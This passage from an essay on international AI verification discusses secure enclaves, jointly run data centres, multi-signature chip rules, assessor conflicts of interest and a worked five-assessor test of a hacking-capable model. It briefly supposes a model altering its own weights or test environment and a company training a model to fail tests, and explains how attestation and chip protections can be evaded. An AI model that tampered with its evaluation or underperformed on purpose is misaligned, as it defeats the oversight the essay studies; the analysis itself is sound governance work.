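Mayhew and Kelley disagree about how close it came to working. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have settled the remaining disputes with more time. Kelley is more doubtful, writing that the risk of leaking designs to inspectors from non-nuclear states was judged too great. Later work partly answered that concern. American and Russian laboratories demonstrated a prototype in 2009, and tests up to 2010 satisfied Russian security officials. But inspectors still had no good reason to trust the lights, because the IAEA never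 authenticated the prototype.

Britain and Norway studied warhead dismantlement together from 2007 to 2015, and worked with the United States and Sweden on information barriers until 2019. A United Nations expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament should start work in 2027 (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

### Testing a model inside protected hardware

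For AI, the closed box could be a protected area of a computer chip, often called a secure enclave. The chip encrypts the data in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which lets outsiders check which program will handle their data before they send any.

In 2024 OpenMined, a privacy software organisation, tried joint access with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. They tested GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had published years earlier, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial showed that the parts of the system could work together, but neither side risked a valuable secret.

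*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such test in which both sides had something to protect. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are private. The evaluation group AVERI supplied secret test questions from the MLCommons consortium. The questions covered subjects including weapons and cyberattacks, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test on the same model with its own private questions.

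One party starts the enclave, and both check its attestation. They upload the model and the test, and the enclave runs code only after both have approved it. It then sends the result to the parties they have chosen. The party that started the enclave can block the test by switching the enclave off, but has no other special power.

Each side may also want to hide some of its code. The software can allow this if the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Google's model relied on too much private code for this to be practical, so AVERI accepted that it could not check everything.

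AVERI also had to rely partly on Google for its protection from Google. The method protects users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them. In this test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the attestation. This arrangement may be acceptable between a company and an evaluator, but the accuser's government would be unlikely to accept it from the host.

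AVERI's staff also read the model's answers. In the hypothetical case, those answers would be working attacks, which the assessors could remember. The body would need to put the scoring program inside the enclave too. The program could then try each attack on its target and report only how many succeeded.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chip maker's version of the technology, explains that attestation covers the initial state, so a report won't reflect an attack that happens after the chip produces it. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights or test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the test would stop at once, but this would require some other system that kept checking.

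A government with physical access to the chips is even harder to defend against. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing AI chips could withstand well-resourced states. Google's test ran on an Nvidia H100, and Harack and colleagues say Nvidia did not intend the protection on that generation of chips to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

Researchers have also built prototypes of other parts of a joint access system. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes software that locks the agreed settings before any participant submits code or data, much like an approved request form. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents a system that logs and signs what a protected AI service discloses. In its test, the messages an outside receiver captured matched those in the log.

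### A data centre that rivals check together

To deal with physical access, Harack and colleagues propose running the tests in a data centre that neither rival controls alone, preferably in a neutral state. Both rivals would inspect and monitor the hardware, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed.

The company would first fingerprint its model and related data in its own data centre. It would then send the model to the neutral centre, encrypted with one key from each side. Computers there would decrypt the model, check it against the fingerprints, run the tests, release only the agreed result and then delete the model. Checking the fingerprints would make it much harder for the company to submit a weaker model than the one it trained.

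The second key could also give the accuser a veto. In one version, the company can't use its own finished model until the accuser releases its key after the tests. That gives the company a reason to cooperate, but the accuser could delay a competitor by continuing to raise inconsistencies.

If the automatic tests left a question open, human assessors could examine selected material inside the centre. They would send out a single bit, yes or no, for each judgement. Harack and colleagues even suggest signalling with flags that observers could see from far outside the building. The assessors would still remember what they had seen, so the restrictions on their later work would matter most here.

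The neutral state could seize the centre, so each rival might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without the other's consent. Either could use that power to stop a test it expected to lose. Disconnecting the centre from all networks would protect its secrets better but make remote monitoring harder for the rivals.

Nobody appears to have built such a centre by late 2026. Harack and colleagues thought construction could begin immediately, but said the centre's security problems had "no publicly-known robust solutions". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that the most demanding level of AI audit, which includes surprise inspections and destructive testing of hardware samples, is not yet feasible.

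The rivals would also face the Trilateral Initiative's authentication problem, with far more complicated equipment. Nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The rivals could build simpler chips together for the monitoring equipment, but the model would still need advanced ones to run at a useful speed. They could take apart a random sample of those but would have to trust the rest.

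## How far the controls could protect AI evidence and findings

An AI body would handle several kinds of evidence, and a control that suits one can be useless for another. Locks, quorums and sealed computers keep people away from files, which works well against a thief who wants the file itself but badly against one who only wants an idea that takes a minute to read.

### Five kinds of evidence

The entries in this table are rough, but the differences between the rows are large.

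| Evidence | Typical size | Can a person remember it? | How long it stays valuable | Who gains most from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | About a terabyte | No | Until similar models are easy to get, perhaps a year or two | States without a leading model |
| Working attacks from a test | A few pages of code each | The idea, often; the exact code, rarely | Until someone fixes the software | Intelligence services and criminals |
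| Test questions | A hundred programs | The subjects, yes | Until the test, or longer if the body reuses them | The company under assessment |
| Training methods | From a sentence to a long document | Often | Until competitors find the same idea | Close competitors |
| Newly found security flaws | Often a paragraph | Yes | Until users replace the flawed system | Intelligence services |

An assessor who memorised 3,000 characters of model weights a day and typed them out at home would need about 900,000 years to copy a terabyte. A thief therefore needs equipment, which is why quorums, seals and limits on how fast data leaves a building are suitable for protecting the weights.

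Access controls cannot protect a training idea that fits in a sentence of about 150 characters once an assessor has read it, and such an idea can be enormously valuable. In arguing for limits on AI research, Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls threefold each year, and that one invention, the transformer, cut it 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Few ideas are that valuable, and a thief's colleagues would still have to make the stolen idea work.

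The host state's assessor has the most reason to protect the model's weights but the least reason to protect the test questions, because a company that sees the questions early can train its model to fail them and so appear less hazardous. The lagging state's assessor wants a finding of high hazard, so they would probably keep the questions safe, but they have the most reason to take the weights. A single clearance for all the evidence would therefore show each item to the person with the most reason to take it. The body needs a separate access list for each kind of evidence.

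The body can also make some evidence less dangerous. If its staff plant artificial flaws in the hundred test programs, the model's attacks will work only against those programs. The techniques might still carry over to real software, and the company could argue that planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. The model might also discover a flaw that nobody planted, which would give the body secret information it had not asked for.

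### A discovery too dangerous to publish

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards that should withstand quantum computers. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

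Just over four months earlier, Anthropic had been much more open. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

The December discoveries are evidence of a dangerous capability and are also dangerous themselves. Anyone who doubts them will want to see the method. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, a complete attack is easy to check because its discoverers can send the code to others, who run it and see whether it recovers keys. A subtle speedup is harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem states the right thing.

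Assessors could check a complete attack without receiving the code. The host's assessor and the accuser's would each create ten new key pairs, publish the public keys and keep the private keys secret. If the company returned all twenty private keys, it would prove that it could break the system without revealing how. This test wouldn't work for a weakness that reduces the computing power an attack needs but still leaves the attack impractical to run. The December findings may concern such a weakness. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

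The companies and the Trump administration kept the matter secret for months, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The National Security Agency is now considering whether to require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research, and whether to require that the agency see significant findings first, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a reprinted Reuters report. The report's sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the agency's request, though VandeHei was unsure whether every company had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

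Other governments may disagree, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American communications, and could benefit from a few months of exclusive knowledge. The rest of the world also cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. An international body would do better to tell the people who maintain the affected systems first, then give all its members the same warning on the same day. It should withhold the method, since some members' spies would use it before everyone had finished the repairs.

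Even a careful announcement reveals some information. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the newer standards were safe and that the weaknesses had nothing to do with Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind many of those standards. This reassured users, but it also helped other researchers rule out places to look for the weaknesses. The IAEA revealed less about the Libyan bomb drawings by calling them "consistent with" a weapon, but readers could not tell from this whether the bomb would work.

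Secrecy about a discovery also lasts only until someone else makes it. Two companies found these weaknesses independently, so others probably can. If four other groups each had a 20 per cent chance of finding them within a year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 59 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, so a year of secrecy would help them. If the weaknesses allowed decryption, though, secrecy would not protect messages that a spy had already recorded.

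### What Washington and Beijing could hide from each other

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains some of the most detailed rules yet written for handling such evidence. Its technical body answers to an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. A state that suspects a site in another state can request a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees, the host has 24 hours to grant access. Both states must approve the inspectors. The inspectors must take "absolute care" to protect sensitive information and may pass on only information relevant to the treaty. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

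These rules protect a site from prying inspectors. But the draft's sharing clause gives the United States and China everything the technical body holds, so the only limit on what they receive is the inspector's judgement about what to hand over.

Developers could keep little about their training methods secret. Before any training run large enough to need approval, the developer must submit all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The draft also restricts research into better methods, which offsets some of this exposure because there are fewer new ideas to steal when everyone has to use the same techniques. A company's training data could still be very valuable.

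The rules on model weights conflict. The technical body can demand copies of a model during and after training, and the sharing clause seems to require the body to give those copies to both powers, despite the ban on access to other states' models without the owner's consent. A lawyer would probably argue that the specific rule about models overrides the general one about information, but the protection of weights shouldn't depend on that argument. The rules on test results also conflict, since one clause allows the technical body to give states a summary and another requires it to give two of them everything.

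The conflict is worst for whistleblowers. Under the draft, people can report violations in confidence, and the technical body may reveal their identities only when strictly necessary. But if a Chinese engineer gives the technical body their name and reports a hidden Chinese data centre, the report would apparently go to the Chinese government under the sharing clause. An American engineer would face the same risk from the US government. The draft also permits anonymous reports, which helps, but in a small project the details may still identify the writer.

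So the United States and China could hide from each other mainly what their own intelligence services know and what the technical body never receives, such as code that its staff only read on site. Other states would see much less. This arrangement makes sense if the main danger is a secret race between the two powers, because each would find it hard to fool the other. Other states would have to trust them, much as the elected members of the Security Council had to trust the five permanent members over Iraq's declaration.

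A small change would preserve most of the benefit. The technical body could give both powers a full list of what it holds and let their assessors examine any item in its own rooms, but give them copies only of agreed types of evidence, such as chip counts and inspection reports. Weights, attack code and whistleblowers' names would stay with the technical body. The two powers might refuse, because they would then depend on the technical body to keep an honest list.

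### Chips that answer to several governments

Another approach would move some of the checking from people to the chips that run AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, describe a security processor that sits beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could confirm what the chip had been doing, and an inspector would need to see only the result. It could also block anything that broke an agreed set of rules, such as training above a certain size when the model had not passed safety tests.

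In the basic version, the processor accepts new rules only if every member of a small group of major states has signed them with its own cryptographic key. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and the chips then lock down. A majority of the group could extend the existing rules, so one state could not shut off everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

That remedy could fail if all the states signed stricter rules and a few of them then secretly signed an extension of the old ones for a hidden data centre. Chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, but it would also let a smaller group block the extension and use that power as leverage over the whole system.

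The states could also vote on changes to the rules, with any k of n votes enough to pass a change. Blocking a change then takes n − k + 1 votes. If there are ten votes and a change needs seven, a state needs four votes to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few, because three blocking votes would leave seven to pass the change. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because the others might otherwise agree on rules that slow down one country's chips.

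The same suspicion affects how the chips are built. Two blocs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed, which applies the two-person rule to hardware. Each bloc could also build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. States outside both blocs could trust such a device if they believed the blocs were not colluding.

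These chips would be better at catching large-scale cheating than at preventing a leak. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing one finished device in a thousand. If someone has compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. But a thief may need to compromise only one device to copy a powerful model, and the chance of testing that one is 0.1 per cent. Sending devices to customers at random would help, because the thief could not predict where the compromised one would end up, but it would not stop someone from tampering with a device after delivery.

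Chips also cannot verify everything a finding has to cover. Whether a computation is harmful often depends on how someone uses the result. A chip might prove that a test ran on the right model with the agreed settings, but people would still have to decide whether a hundred programs and fifty attempts were a fair test of danger.

### Too few people to choose from

Those people would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, but even at the bottom of the AI range, an engineer would earn in one year what an inspector earns in about four to six.

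The pool of qualified people is also small. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff worldwide, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the best models. Testing a model takes different skills from building one, so the body could recruit beyond this group, but it would still need people with the right nationality and clearance who would accept an inspector's salary.

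The chemical weapons inspectorate limits staff to seven years, which already forces out experienced people, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A similar limit at an AI body with 20 assessors would remove about three a year. A longer limit might not help as much as it would in chemistry, because AI changes every 6 to 24 months and an assessor who spent ten years away from industry could lose touch with the field.

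Paying 20 assessors $500,000 a year each could solve part of this problem. The total of $10 million a year is far less than a leading company spends on training a single model. Governments would probably object to paying international officials more than their own ministers earn.

The body would also depend on the staff of the companies it assesses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests inspecting AI developers through interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. Assessors would need the company's engineers to explain this material, and the engineers could steer them away from awkward evidence without lying. Assessors can partly protect themselves by asking two engineers the same question separately.

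An assessor's nationality is no guide to their commercial ties. An assessor from a state with no obvious stake might own $1 million of shares in the accuser's AI company. If a positive finding against a competitor raised the share price by 5 per cent, the assessor would gain $50,000, or roughly half a year's pay. Other assessors may have worked for the host's company or taken research money from it, or may hope to work there next. The company can reward a lenient assessor with a later job offer as effectively as with a bribe, and the job offer is usually legal.

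The body could require assessors to declare and sell their shares, and bar them for two years after they leave from working for companies they assessed. Continuing to pay them during that time would cost less than $800,000 a year, with about six former assessors on the payroll at once at $130,000 each. The ban would be hard to enforce if an assessor's home government were unwilling to help.

### Repeating the test

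A second team can check a finding without judging anyone's loyalty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, at least two approved laboratories must analyse any sample that inspectors take off site, and the inspected state may keep a portion to analyse itself. The laboratories also receive control samples, some clean and some containing a known chemical, without being told which is which. This makes it possible to detect when a laboratory reports nerve agent in a clean sample or misses it in a contaminated one.

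AI evidence suits this method in one respect, because testing doesn't use up a model as it can a chemical sample. Two teams can test exactly the same model and use a digital fingerprint to prove that they did. They can work on the same machine on different days, which avoids creating a second copy that could be stolen.

The body could also borrow the control samples by giving each team two unlabelled models along with the one under assessment, one known to be weak at hacking and one known to be strong. If a team scored all three as harmless, the body would have reason to doubt its assessment. However, experienced assessors can often recognise a model from its style, so a dishonest team might work out which score to slant.

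Two honest teams will rarely get the same score, because a model may fail at a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of breaking into each of the hundred programs, independently of the others. Each team's count would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about 7. The counts would fall within 14 of each other about 95 per cent of the time, so a gap of 25 would call for a third test.

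Duplicate testing can't catch an error that both teams share. If both use the same scoring software and it cuts the model off too early, they will agree on the wrong answer. Each team should write its own software to the same rules. This doubles the demand for scarce specialists, so the body might reserve it for cases where the finding would stop a company's training.

### Voting on a finding

If the five assessors in the example decided by majority vote, and the two on each side voted according to their interests, the one with no stake would decide every case. If that person were right 80 per cent of the time, the team would be too. Anyone who wanted to buy a finding would need to bribe only that person.

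Adding neutral assessors helps more than adding interested ones. If the team has three neutral members instead of one, it has seven members in total, and a majority must include at least two of the neutral members. If each neutral member is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Requiring all seven members to agree would be much worse, because the host could then block every positive finding.

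Treaties also differ in what happens when governments cannot agree. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a challenge inspection to go ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. The nuclear test-ban treaty would require 30 votes out of 51 to begin an inspection. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require the consent of every Council member, so at first the United States could block an inspection of an American site and China an inspection of a Chinese one. The Council would also decide by consensus whether a state had broken the treaty. Neither country is likely to vote that it has done so, so in practice each would act on its own conclusions about the other, as the Americans did at Votkinsk.

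An AI body could avoid much of the voting if its member states agreed before the test on what would cross the threshold, such as a model breaking into at least 50 of the hundred programs. The assessors would then count the programs it broke into and vote only on smaller questions, such as whether a particular attack really worked. A biased vote on one program would change the count by at most one.

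A numerical rule is unreliable when the model's success rate is near the threshold. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding with each program, two teams would both count at least 50 successes about 97 per cent of the time. If it has a 50 per cent chance, one team would count at least 50 and the other fewer about half the time. The states would need to decide in advance what a split result means. They could fairly treat it as a reason to test again, but the company should pause in the meantime, since it would otherwise benefit from every repeat test.

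### When an assessor disagrees

Some assessors will honestly believe a finding is wrong, but the evidence they need to prove it may be secret. A dispute at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, shows how badly this can go.

In April 2018, an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed more than 40 people. The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Two inspectors disagreed with how the mission had reached that conclusion. One, an engineer, Ian Henderson, had written an assessment that the two gas cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The other had complained in writing in June 2018 that managers' changes to an interim report misrepresented the evidence. Both documents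 leaked in 2019.

The inspectors said managers had sidelined most of the people who had worked in Douma and ignored their evidence. The OPCW's director general, Fernando Arias, replied that Henderson had not been a member of the mission and had written the assessment without authority or full information, and that the other inspector had left before most of the analysis. Henderson insisted that he had been part of the team. An investigation that Arias commissioned concluded in 2020 that both men had broken their duty of confidentiality.

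A separate OPCW team reported in January 2023 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. It considered and rejected the theory that someone had staged the scene. The weight of the published evidence therefore favours the official conclusion. The OPCW could still have treated its dissenters badly, but outsiders could not easily judge this because they saw only leaked fragments from one side and official summaries from the other. Syria and Russia, which denied that Syrian forces had carried out the attack, used the leaks to discredit the whole investigation.

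A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 was similar. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three rejected this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that OpenAI's explanation of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

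Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without seeing what the researchers shared, and the company says it had to protect that information. In both cases, the organisation that owned the secrets also decided whether critics who had embarrassed it had misused them. It may still have decided correctly.

Whistleblower rules would cover only some of these people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be among the more effective ways of checking AI agreements. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives strong protection to people who report violations, cancelling their non-disclosure agreements and offering them asylum. This would probably cover an assessor who thought the technical body had wrongly cleared a dangerous model, but probably not one who thought it had wrongly condemned a safe model, because the second assessor would be reporting a mistake by the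 technical body and not a violation by a state. Few researchers will accuse their own government in interviews, because the draft allows their home state to oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct by the interviewers.

The body could let team members dissent through classified channels. UNSCOM expected team members to write their disagreement into the report. An AI body could go further and send each dissent to a small panel of cleared experts who had not worked on the case and did not answer to its director. A security officer could remove dangerous details from the copy for member states but could not change the argument. If someone broke the secrecy rules, one group should rule on the breach and a different group should decide whether the finding was wrong.

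The body could also publish digital fingerprints of the full report and every dissent on the day it announces its finding. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the contents. Years later, when the software was safe and the model obsolete, the body could release the documents, and anyone could check that nobody had rewritten them. This would do little for a dissenter who needed support at the time, but managers might treat a dissent more carefully if they knew the public would eventually read it.

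### The five assessors, from accusation to finding

Suppose the body adopts all of this before the accuser complains. The member states have agreed that a model crosses the threshold if it breaks into at least 50 of 100 programs, with 50 attempts at each and its safeguards switched off. The assessors' financial declarations show that the one from the state with no stake owns shares in the accuser's company, so the body replaces that assessor with a colleague from the same state.

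The body's staff have prepared 400 programs with planted flaws. The host's assessor must not see the ones used in the test, but worries that some are unfairly easy. The assessor therefore examines 100 chosen at random. The body discards those and draws the 100 test programs at random from the remaining 300. If 12 of the 400 were rigged to be easy, the chance that the assessor's sample included none of them would be about 3 per cent.

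The company takes a digital fingerprint of its model, then encrypts the model and sends it to a data centre that both rivals have checked. If no such centre exists, the test has to run on protected hardware at the company's own site, where the host could take its time attacking the chips. Any three of the five assessors can unlock the model, but at least one must come from the host or the accuser, so the other three assessors cannot unlock it on their own.

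The assessors form two teams, one from the host and the lagging state, the other from the accuser and the customer. The members of each team want opposite findings. In the first team, the host's assessor will not let the other assessor access the weights. In the second, the accuser might not much mind if a small state copied its competitor's model, so the neutral assessor joins them whenever they handle the machine. Each team runs the test on a different day with its own scoring software. The company cannot retrain the model between the tests without changing its fingerprint.

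The first team counts 58 successes and the second counts 63. The host's assessor then challenges 15 of the first team's successes, claiming that the attacks did not work. If all 15 challenges were upheld, the first team's count would fall to 43, and the two teams would differ by 20, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 times. The host's, accuser's and neutral assessors open the 15 disputed attacks together. They uphold two challenges, which leaves the first team with 56, so both counts remain above 50 and the finding is positive.

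Three people have now read attack code, and any of them could describe it after returning home. The attacks are useless against real software because the flaws they exploit were planted, though a good engineer could learn from the techniques. Nobody has read the company's training methods. The body would have opened those only if the scores had been low and there had been some sign that the company had taught the model to fail.

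The host could have tried to stop the test by ordering its assessor to stay home. The other four could still have unlocked the model, because the accuser's assessor was among them. If the company had refused to send the model, a deadline in the treaty would have required it to pause training, but only the host's government could have made the company obey.

The body announces that the model has crossed the threshold. It also discloses the number of attempts allowed, the state of the safeguards and the fact that one assessor dissented, but it does not describe the attacks. In the dissent, the host's assessor argues that no customer will ever use the model without its safeguards, and every member state receives that argument in full.

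A deal between the host and the accuser would be harder to defeat. If both wanted training to continue everywhere, they could uphold all 15 challenges and outvote the neutral assessor by two to one. The lagging state's assessor would know that the original count was 58 and could demand that new reviewers examine the attacks. Finding those reviewers might take weeks, since they would have to be skilled enough to judge an attack and have no stake in the answer.

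The accuser's assessor could also do some damage without breaking any rules. After several days around a competitor's model, they know how quickly it answered, how many chips it needed and which kinds of flaw it found easily. The body's forms don't cover any of this, and the assessor can take the knowledge home.
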